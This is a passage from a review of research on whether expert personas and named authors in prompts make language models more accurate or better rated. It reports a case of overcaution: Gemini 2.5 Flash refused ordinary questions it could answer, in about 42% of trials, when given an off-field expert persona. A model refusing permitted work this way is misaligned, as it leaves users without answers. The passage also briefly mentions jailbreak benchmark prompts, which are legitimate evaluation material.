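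Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. Repetition matters because models are inconsistent on hard questions. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton that a model may get the same hard question right only a few times in 25 or 30 tries.

The researchers report effects as a risk difference:

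RD = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without it.

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved the accuracy of any of the six models, even when the expert's field matched the question. The researchers compared experts in the right field, in an adjacent one (a mathematician for a physics question) and in an unrelated one (an economist for a physics question), and none did significantly better than no persona. The only significant gain on GPQA came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from 2.9 to 16.4 (p = 0.005).

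Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of one model, but it may also be due to chance. Testing eleven personas on six models allows 66 comparisons. If these were independent and no persona had any effect, at least one would reach p = 0.005 or lower about 28% of the time.

On MMLU-Pro, expert personas did not significantly improve accuracy for five of the six models, and the researchers counted nine significant losses on this test. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved modestly with all five of the expert personas they report for it. The engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8, p = 0.002). Five gains are less likely to be luck than one would be, although they aren't independent because they share a baseline. The engineer's gain is an average over questions in law and chemistry as well as engineering, so Gemini 2.0 Flash may have responded to any claim of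 expertise, relevant or not. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such improvement.

Personas with expertise in the wrong field also led Gemini 2.5 Flash to decline to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question (about 42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It could answer the same questions without the persona. The model apparently responded as if being an expert in one subject meant knowing nothing about others.

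Two features of the study limit what the null results show. First, the system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant" in every condition, including the one without a persona, so the study measures what a claim of expertise adds to a claim of intelligence. Second, the two published ranges each extend about six points to either side of the estimate. If the others are similar, the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points, though it still gives good evidence against large, general gains on these models.

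### Levels of expertise, names and favourite colours

If models infer an author's knowledge from a persona, a more knowledgeable persona should produce more accurate answers than a less knowledgeable one, and details unrelated to knowledge should make no difference. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested both predictions on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some tasks are multiple choice, and others require the model to write its own answer.

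The researchers varied expertise in three ways. One set of personas ranged from an uneducated person to someone with a graduate education. Another ranged from experts in an unrelated field to experts in the relevant one. A Gemma model wrote the third set, with three personas for each question, such as experts in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

Accuracy rose slightly with the stated level in all three cases. The average gain per level was 0.7 percentage points for education, 0.2 for the match between fields and 0.8 for specialisation. With six levels of education, that implies a difference of about 3.5 points between the uneducated persona and the graduate, though the graduate persona broke the pattern in a separate comparison. Moving from the wrong field to the right one takes two steps, for a gain of 0.4 points, the same small advantage that Zheng and colleagues found.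 In many individual tasks, accuracy did not detectably follow the order of the levels.

Compared with no persona, the two more specialised kinds of expert persona significantly raised average accuracy. The broad experts did not, and neither did fixed personas such as "an expert in biology", which are closer to what most people write. The largest Llama model improved most. With the middle level of specialisation, its accuracy rose significantly on 37% of tasks and fell significantly on none. The most specialised experts lowered the largest Gemma model's accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

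The specialised personas are the best evidence in this study that a claim of expertise can help. But they may also contain a hint, since a persona such as "an expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the kind of mathematics the problem needs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same topic without the claim of expertise.

The irrelevant details were twelve first names and six favourite colours, as in "Your favorite color is green." For each task, the researchers compared the name or colour that gave the worst result with a prompt that had no persona. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 points.

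Judging each task by its worst result exaggerates the problem. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss, and the comparisons are independent, at least one of six colours will show a false loss in about 14% of tasks, and at least one of twelve names will do so in about 26%. The lowest figure in the study is therefore no higher than chance would produce. The highest is well above that level, and a separate analysis that did not select the worst cases also found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average. Instructing the model not to let irrelevant attributes affect its answers helped only models with at least 70 billion weights.

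Even a persona that doesn't indicate ability can therefore change a score. This makes a gain of a point or two from an expert persona harder to interpret, because it could come from the extra words in the prompt.

### Newer results

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much better results for expert personas. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on seven tests of mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension. Their expert prompt combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. In about two-thirds of the combinations of model and test, it beat both the question alone and the question followed by "Let's think step by step", by up to 44 points.

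These results are weaker than they look because Khan and colleagues chose the expert prompts after seeing the scores. For most of the open models, they tried two roles, each in three positions (before the question, after it, or split around it), and reported only the best of the six. Each baseline had a single wording. Suppose all eight prompts were equally good and only chance separated their scores. The highest score would then belong to an expert prompt in

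6 / (6 + 2) = 75%

of cases. The same calculation gives 60% for models with three expert prompts and 92% for those with 24. Winning two-thirds of the time is therefore what we might see if expert roles had no effect at all. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they caution against reading much into small gains.

The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. The starting score is close to guessing among AQuA's five options, yet the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 52.0% with the same baseline prompt. The scoring program looked for the first letter or number that could be an answer, and it may have misread many of Gemma 3's replies. If so, a prompt that changed the format of the replies could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

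A smaller experiment in the same study removed the step-by-step instruction and compared an expert role with the plain question on six models. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose for all six, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. It rose for three models on AQuA and fell for four on OpenBookQA, a common-sense test. Khan and colleagues had picked roles that did well on these same tests, which probably inflates the gains. Still, the consistent results on TriviaQA mean that an expert role may have a small benefit.

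*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, found that every expert persona it tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, although some improved the judged quality of other answers.

It is unclear whether expert personas make the leading models of 2026 more accurate, because Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models and the newest models in the Wharton study date from 2025. If expert personas once worked mainly by getting models to write out their steps, they should do less for models that already do so. The lack of significant gains for o3-mini and o4-mini fits this explanation, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had no significant gains either. Meincke says people assumed personas would help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

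### Why claims of ignorance have a larger effect

Telling a model that it knows little lowers its scores more reliably than telling it that it is an expert raises them. In the Wharton study, all three low-knowledge personas made o4-mini less accurate on GPQA. The toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The same pattern appears in the older GPT-3.5 results when we compare each role with the four unrelated ones (police, farmer, doctor and writer) instead of with no role. The unrelated roles averaged about 58% on AQuA. The teacher scored 6 points above that average and the mathematician 2 points above, while the careless student scored 6 points below it and the math rookie 13 points below.

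One explanation is that models already answer almost as well as they can, so a claim of expertise has little left to improve. The mixture of sources from the first section shows how this works. Let s be the share of answers that resemble an expert's, and let the other answers resemble a novice's:

accuracy = s × (expert accuracy) + (1 − s) × (novice accuracy).

As an invented example, suppose expert answers are right 70% of the time and novice answers 30%, and that instruction tuning has already raised s, the share of expert answers, to 95%. Accuracy without a persona would be 68%. A perfect expert cue would raise it by only 2 points, to 70%, but a cue that lowered s to 50% would cut it by 18 points, to 50%. Karvonen's chess model showed the same asymmetry on standard boards.

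However, some of these personas not only suggest an ignorant author but also come close to asking for wrong answers. An instruction-tuned model that is told it thinks the moon is made of cheese may give wrong answers because it is following the prompt. The layperson prompt is a fairer test of the conditioning argument because it describes a lack of training but doesn't ask for mistakes. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary written with the help of AI, notes that the toddler prompt consistently hurt performance, whereas the effect of the layperson prompt varied by model.

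When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur", scores fell in all 18 combinations of six models and three tests, by an average of about 4.5%. But replacing "expert" with "top", which should signal just as much ability, also lowered scores, by about 2.6%. They compared both versions with the prompt that had scored best, so almost any change was likely to look harmful. The difference between the two drops, about 2%, is a better estimate of the effect of claiming to be an amateur.

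Models can also lose points for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When Khan and colleagues told each model that it was a poet, GPT-4o-mini's score on AQuA fell from 78.7% to 20.1%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 55.5% to 3.9%. Gemma 2 scored well below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, probably because the scoring program found no valid answer in many of its replies. A persona can lower a score through refusals and formatting problems, but it can raise the score only if the model gives more correct answers that the program recognises.

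A model's descriptions can become much less informative when it imitates someone who knows little. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe 196 kinds of car as people of different ages might, then had an image-recognition program match the descriptions with photographs. The program's accuracy was 54.9% with descriptions from a 20-year-old persona and about 4% with those from a two-year-old persona, which described different cars in much the same words. The model's other descriptions show that it could still tell the cars apart, but it left out the details because a two-year-old would have.

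### What tests with known answers leave out

Defenders of expert personas can reply that nobody needs a persona to answer an exam question. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that the accuracy of final answers does not fully describe what personas do, and measures features such as the depth of the expert content and whether the model completes every step of a procedure. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) likewise scores open-ended answers on several aspects of quality. Basil and colleagues partly agree, and think personas may be useful for setting the tone, giving context or changing the perspective of an answer.

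The objection does identify a limit of the evidence. Someone who asks for a tax analyst may want to know which risks an analyst would raise, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that. A job title can also give the model useful information about the task, such as who will read the answer and how much detail they expect.

The null results still count against the claim that personas make models more accurate. They come from the same kind of test on which Kong and colleagues and Salewski and colleagues first reported gains, and Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues also included problems that required a full written solution. If a persona gave a model better access to its knowledge, graduate-level science questions would be a good place to see the benefit.

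The effect of expert personas on factual accuracy in long answers remains largely untested. A model that writes as a medical expert might include more correct details, more false ones, or both, and a multiple-choice test that scores only the chosen letter would not detect this. The answer might also sound more authoritative than it should. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues warn that an expert persona can lead users to overestimate a model's reliability, even though irrelevant details such as a favourite colour can change its answers.

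## Do expert personas improve writing, advice and other judged work?

Human and model judges often rate essays, advice and explanations as deeper or more professional when a model writes them under an expert persona. But personas tend to make answers longer, more technical and more confident, and some judges reward those features for their own sake. There is some evidence that personas change what an answer covers, but very little evidence that they make the answer more correct.

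### How judges score an answer

A judge can rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers. Checking facts takes more effort than noticing a fluent style, so a judge in a hurry may rely on style.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found this in human raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in answers from several models, and another group rated the same answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors did.

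The researchers then changed the tone of the answers with instructions that the raters couldn't see. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", which is close to an expert persona. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own careful checks, and they missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. The models date from 2023, but better models would not remove this bias because it is in the human raters.

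Model judges differ in how they respond to answer length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether they prefer longer answers when the extra text is filler. Three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Whether a persona that lengthens answers appears to improve them might therefore depend on the judge.

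### ExpertPrompting

The best-known early result comes from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing the ideal expert for each request, then answer the request with that paragraph in the prompt. The researchers removed phrases that revealed the persona, such as "As a physicist", from the answers. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert version in 48.5% of them and the plain version in 23%.

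The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108, so this preference may have been partly for longer answers. When a single line told the model to imagine it was an expert, its answers averaged 109 words, so the extra length came from the detailed description.

The description can also work as an outline. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description listed subatomic particles, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. Unlike the plain answer, the expert answer then explained which forces hold the atom together. This improved the content, but asking the model to list the relevant topics first might have achieved the same thing without a persona.

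*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning tasks and found that accuracy rose by an average of only 1%, which chance could explain (p = 0.21). The original claim was about which answers GPT-4 preferred, so this is not a direct replication. But the result is consistent with Wharton's finding that no expert persona reliably raised accuracy on hard science questions.

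### Twelve personas on six models

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, March 2026) tries to explain why personas help with some tasks and hurt with others. It tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral, and two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

Eight of the twelve personas were experts matched to the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The other four, such as a "safety monitor", described behaviour. Each persona came in three lengths, from about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to about 150. The researchers placed it in either the system prompt or the user's message. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rated each MT-Bench answer from 1 to 10.

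With the longest personas, scores rose by 0.65 points for Extraction (pulling information out of a text), 0.60 for STEM and 0.40 for Reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for Coding, 0.20 for Humanities and 0.10 for Math. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest.

These figures seem to describe Qwen2.5 alone, since none of the other four models with full published results scored above 68.4% on MMLU even without a persona. The table, calculated from those results, shows how each model's MT-Bench scores changed with the matching expert persona.

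| Category | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −1.35 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Math | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 | +0.60 | +1.45 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
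| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 | +0.40 | +0.07 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 | +0.70 | −0.47 |
| Average | −0.03 | +0.23 | −1.58 | +0.22 | −0.05 |

Scores for Qwen2.5 and Llama moved in the same direction in seven of the eight categories, which suggests a real pattern, but Mistral did worse in every category and the two reasoning models improved at coding. Writing scores, which people might most expect a professional writer persona to raise, improved in only one model, and only by 0.10.

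Each category has ten questions, so one answer that drops by six points lowers the category score by 0.6. Qwen2.5's Coding score with the persona is 6.75, plus or minus 1.0, so a fall of 0.65 could easily be chance. The two sets of figures for Qwen2.5 also differ, with Extraction up by 0.65 in one and 0.20 in the other.

### Refusing harmful requests

In this study, "alignment" means the behaviour that instruction tuning teaches, such as matching a requested format and tone, satisfying users' preferences and refusing harmful requests. This is narrower than the sense Hubinger and colleagues intended.

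The longest safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. That is 14 more refusals across 79 prompts, while the shortest version added seven. Llama's refusal rate on the same test rose from 19.0% to 29.1%, and Mistral's stayed at 68.4%.

The longest version also tells the model to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so some of its effect probably comes from that direct instruction. All three safety tests contain harmful requests, so they can't show whether the persona also makes a model refuse harmless ones.

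The two reasoning models refused almost nothing, with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra training had erased the models' safety training. But they cut off every reply at 256 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may not have reached its answer by then. Each model also judged its own refusals, which is another possible source of error.

### Does a persona trade recall for instruction-following?

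Hu and colleagues propose that models learn facts and basic reasoning in pre-training, and learn style, format and refusal in instruction tuning. On this account, a persona strengthens instruction-following but weakens recall. This would explain why longer personas reduced MMLU accuracy more but produced more refusals.

All five models with full results lost accuracy on MMLU. Mistral lost only 1.4 points, while Llama fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. But the average score over all twelve personas, relevant or not, was about as low as the score with the matching expert, so the claim of expertise didn't cause the drop.

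Llama's result on social science questions is also hard to explain as a loss of recall. Its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% when the persona was just a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant". That is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so a prompt that pushed the model towards one letter would produce a score like this even if its recall were intact. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas usually caused no significant loss of accuracy in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

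The split between the MT-Bench categories is also debatable. The study counts Math as a test of pre-trained ability, partly because it needs logical reasoning, but counts Reasoning as a test of alignment because the answers benefit from structure. The study could easily have assigned the categories differently if the scores had come out the other way.

The account also implies that personas should make models follow instructions better. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested this on newer models and found the opposite. Ji, Lee and colleagues took real requests that gave a chatbot a role, then wrote a version of each without the role. They added the same checkable constraints, such as a word count or a forbidden word, to both versions. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how the role changed scores, in percentage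 points of each scale.

| Model | Strict instruction-following | Expert depth | Completeness of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
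| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

A program checked whether the answers met the constraints, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop in the first column. The drop remained after adjusting for answer length. It was largest for constraints on the text's content and smaller for constraints on its outer structure.

The two studies may be measuring different things. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a professional email. The response with the persona added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, and scored 9 instead of 7. A judge may see these additions as better format-following, although the user hadn't asked for any of them. A model can produce more professional-looking documents while getting worse at following exact instructions.

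### Deeper answers

The gains in depth are better evidence that a persona can change content. Ji and colleagues generated a checklist for each task from the version without a role, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored both sets of answers against it. Three people scored 100 pairs of answers without knowing which prompt produced which answer, and they agreed with the model about as often as with one another. The gains in depth and completeness also remained when Gemini, GPT and Claude models judged the answers, and after adjustment for length.

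In one case, a user wanted a framework for detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model described a generic prediction program when it was given no role. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", it named a technique for handling rare cases. It also warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury, which would matter to a clinician if it's correct.

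It is unclear whether personas make such claims more accurate, because they raised domain correctness scores with judges from some model families and lowered them with others. Personas also led models to add more unsupported specific details. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, 7.3% of persona responses failed the check for such details, most often because of statistics or named institutions, but nobody checked whether the details were false. The increase disappeared after adjustment for length, so it seems to come from longer responses.

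Expert roles can also make answers deeper but less clear. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5. With a role chosen to suit each question, depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over all six measures hardly changed (4.390 without a role, 4.382 with one). The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, which partly accounts for both shifts. Answers written with a role were also longer, and the comparison didn't adjust for length.

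### What clinicians preferred

Few studies have asked professionals to judge answers written under a persona in their own field. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested medical language models with emergency physician, emergency nurse and helpful assistant personas, and with no persona. Three clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing the persona. When they were at least 50% confident in their judgement, they preferred the medical persona 77.5% of the time for safety and 59.2% of the time for reasoning quality.

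The reasoning result is weak evidence, because the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of those judgements. The safety result is more convincing but comes from a small and unusual sample. The clinicians also co-wrote the study, and they saw only cases on which three model judges had all agreed. Half of these cases favoured the medical persona and half did not, so clinicians who always agreed with the model judges would have preferred the medical persona half the time. Unless their confident judgements came mostly from one half of the sample, they often disagreed with the model judges.

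The same study also had models decide whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department, a task with reference answers. Medical personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points for emergency patients with a suspected stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points in primary care.

A change in the models' default answer could explain both results. Medical personas made the models recommend emergency care more often, by up to 21 points. This would raise accuracy where most patients need emergency care and lower it where most do not, even if the models' clinical judgement stayed the same.

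Results in health coaching are similarly mixed. The review *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* describes one study in which prompts written as a health professional generally produced answers closer to clinical guidelines than prompts written as a patient, although the patient prompts worked better for nutrition.

### Choosing when to use a persona

If personas help with some requests and hurt with others, a system could apply them selectively. Hu and colleagues built one called PRISM, which works as follows:

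1. The model writes requests suited to each of the twelve personas.
2. It answers each request with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. A small network, the gate, learns to predict from a request whether the persona will win.
5. A small set of added weights learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt. The gate switches these weights on or off for each request.

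At first, the researchers had Mistral rate each of its own answers separately. It rated its answers as a mathematician better in 68 of 100 comparisons, although the outside judge's Math score for the same persona was almost three points lower. They concluded that Mistral gave high ratings to long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. The outside judge also rated each MT-Bench answer separately, so a similar bias may have inflated some of the gains reported above.

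PRISM raised the overall score from 71.8 to 73.5 for Qwen2.5, from 67.5 to 70.3 for Llama and from 79.9 to 81.5 for Mistral. This score averages the MT-Bench, MMLU and safety results on a 100-point scale. The reasoning models gained less than a point. For Qwen2.5, the gate switched the added weights on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, which kept accuracy at 71.7%. The gate was not very accurate. It made the right choice 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for always leaving the persona out. Much of the benefit may come from avoiding personas on exam questions.

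Users can't add weights to a commercial model, but they can choose when to include a persona. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, a well-chosen role slightly raised scores for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, from 4.376 to 4.403 on a five-point scale. It lowered scores for explanations, such as how interest rates affect inflation, from 4.435 to 4.319. Using the role only for advice would have raised the average score from about 4.39 to 4.41, a very small gain.

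### Content or presentation?

The evidence suggests that expert personas can change both the content of an answer and its presentation. Some gains in depth remained after adjustment for length, and together with the human checks, they indicate that some models cover more of what a specialist would raise when given a persona. The higher ratings in other studies could come largely from length, terminology and layout. None of these studies shows that the added material is more often correct.

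A better test would separate the content of an answer from its style. Researchers could take answers written with and without a persona, and rewrite each in both a plain style and an expert style, at the same length and with the same claims. Professionals who don't know which prompt produced each answer would then choose between them and check each claim. If they preferred the persona's content in both styles, the gain would be in content, but if they preferred the expert style regardless of the prompt, it would be in presentation.

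The test should also include a prompt that specifies the same depth, structure and audience without naming an expert. If that prompt worked equally well, the persona would be a convenient way to describe the desired answer, and the model would not need to infer a better author.

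## Do named authors and reputable sources raise quality or truthfulness?

A prompt can credit a text to a person or institution, for example by putting "by Marie Curie" under a title. An expert persona describes the model rather than the document, and doesn't name anyone. A prompt can also say which answer an expert favours, as in "Professor Lee thinks the answer is B". This report doesn't count that as a cue because it makes a claim about the question itself. A model that repeated B would score higher or lower depending on whether the professor was right.

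If the conditioning argument is correct, the effect of a name depends on the text that usually follows it in the training data. In a chess game record, the players' names come before the moves they made. In ordinary prose, a famous name may come before the person's own words, a biography, a parody or a false quotation. Names should therefore work best in formats that use them to label who produced the content.

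Naming an author or a reputable source in a prompt changes what models write, but few tests measure whether the result is better. The largest gain in truthfulness from such a prompt came mostly from models declining to answer.

### The technical-report example

Hubinger and colleagues gave the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The model responded that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the model wrote an introduction saying that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem".

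The heading changed the output from a text that denies a solution exists to one that claims to have one, but a reader learns no more about alignment from the second text than from the first. The first recommends defining the system's goals and then a framework for its behaviour. The second promises a set of principles and strategies without naming any.

Hubinger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the output, and running the same prompt again would give no new information. The new heading added both an institution and a type of document, so only testing other wordings could show what caused the change. "Technical Report" might have had the same effect without "ARC", because technical reports usually open by stating what they present.

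Instruction tuning also makes this example harder to interpret, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious assistant might tell a user that alignment is complex and has no single solution. The longer heading may have made the model continue a document instead of replying as an assistant, regardless of what it had learned about the institution. Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of these prompts on davinci, a base model, but at temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text.

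The example also doesn't measure correctness, since nobody has a full solution to compare with the model's attempt. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that such prompts produce "at least seemingly better outputs".

### Author lines in code

Code allows a stricter test, because software can check it for known security flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested the August 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. That version relied on OpenAI's Codex models.

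The researchers asked Copilot to complete a Python function that removes an email address from a website's subscription database. The function is vulnerable to SQL injection if it pastes the address straight into a database command, because an attacker can then enter a command instead of an address. They requested 25 suggestions per prompt, discarded duplicates and code that would not run, and checked the rest with a program called CodeQL.

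They then varied one detail of the prompt at a time. Two variations added a line naming the file's author. One named Andrey Petrov, lead author of urllib3, which the researchers call Python's most popular third-party library. They expected that many people had checked his code for security errors. The other named Hammond Pearce, the lead author of their own paper.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions | Share |
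|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author line names Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author line names Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Comment adds "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Misspelled comments and function names | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Comment describing the function removed | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |

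Petrov's name seems to help and Pearce's to hurt, but the counts are small, and either difference from the original prompt could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.73 for Petrov and p ≈ 0.14 for Pearce). The difference between the two names is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), but the study's 17 prompts allow many such comparisons, and the test assumes that the suggestions are independent.

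The original prompt may also have produced unusually few vulnerable suggestions. Of the 16 changes to it, 12 increased the number of vulnerable suggestions, including the addition of a note that the SQL injection flaw had been fixed. Across the 15 prompts without an added database function, 36% of suggestions were vulnerable. If all 15 had the same underlying rate, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The data therefore give little reason to think that either name had any effect.

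Even if Pearce's name had a real effect, it would be hard to attribute to his reputation, because the study didn't test ordinary or invented names for comparison. An unfamiliar name might have had the same effect. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found that even arbitrary first names can change a model's accuracy.

The code already in the file made a much bigger difference. Pearce and colleagues conclude that vulnerable or secure database code elsewhere in the file is the strongest predictor of what Copilot will write. This fits the conditioning argument, but Copilot could also copy the technique from a nearby function without inferring anything about how careful the author is.

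Copilot has changed since 2021. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of research on the tool, reports that newer versions have improved but still produce insecure code.

### Names and ratings in chess records

Chess records suit author cues. The standard text format, PGN, lists the players' names and ratings in a header before the moves, so a model trained on such records can learn which moves go with which players.

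Some researchers try to get stronger chess play from general language models by putting famous players and high ratings in the prompt. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a header that announces a game between Magnus Carlsen (rated 2900) and Garry Kasparov (rated 2800). The header derives from work by Nicholas Carlini, and at least two versions exist. The version in Carlini's blog post gives Kasparov the white pieces and states the result of the game, while the version in the code gives Carlsen the white pieces and omits the result. A stated result is a separate cue, because it tells the model how the game will end. Because the header combines famous names with high ratings, a gain over a plain prompt would not show which of them had helped.

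Stating a skill rating in the prompt can have little effect, even on a language model trained on chess. In *ChessGPT* (2023), researchers varied the rating and scored whether the model's next move suited that level of skill, but the scores changed only slightly. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned an average way of playing for all ratings.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) points to two possible reasons. If a model treats each rating as a separate symbol, it sees only a few games for any one rating, and nothing tells it that two ratings five points apart mean nearly the same thing. The paper's own model, Allie, learns one representation of weak play and one of strong play, and mixes them according to the rating k:

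eₖ = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A rating of 500 gives pure weak play, 3000 gives pure strong play, and 1750 gives an equal mixture of the two. A general language model has to infer from its training text what a typed rating means.

*CHSM8* (2026) tests names more cleanly. Its model was built to follow style instructions, such as "play like" followed by a player's name. The test used 1,398 games that were not in the model's training data, played by ten current players. For all ten, the model predicted the player's moves better with the right name than with a wrong one.

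The named prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning a separate model on each player's games. It matched the player's exact move 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the fine-tuned models. Its cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves actually played, was slightly better (2.957 against 2.982).

This is good evidence that a name can select a style when a model has learned to use it, but not that the name makes the model play better. A model that imitates a player perfectly also imitates that player's mistakes. The current players all came from a list of the world's top 100, so their names distinguish one strong player from another rather than strong players from weak ones.

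### Prompting with a writer's name

People often ask a model to imitate a famous author in the hope of better prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested such imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of a given author.

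Along with the author's name, both writers and models received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. Each fine-tuned copy learned to reproduce an excerpt from its description, length and author's name.

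Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style or, in a separate task, the better-written one. The readers were the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the AI passage. These make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds for it are p/(1 − p) and the odds for the human passage are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

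odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]².

An odds ratio of 0.16 therefore means readers chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. The formula's results closely match the four probabilities the researchers publish for the fine-tuned models. The prompting percentages below come from the same formula.

| Condition and readers | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
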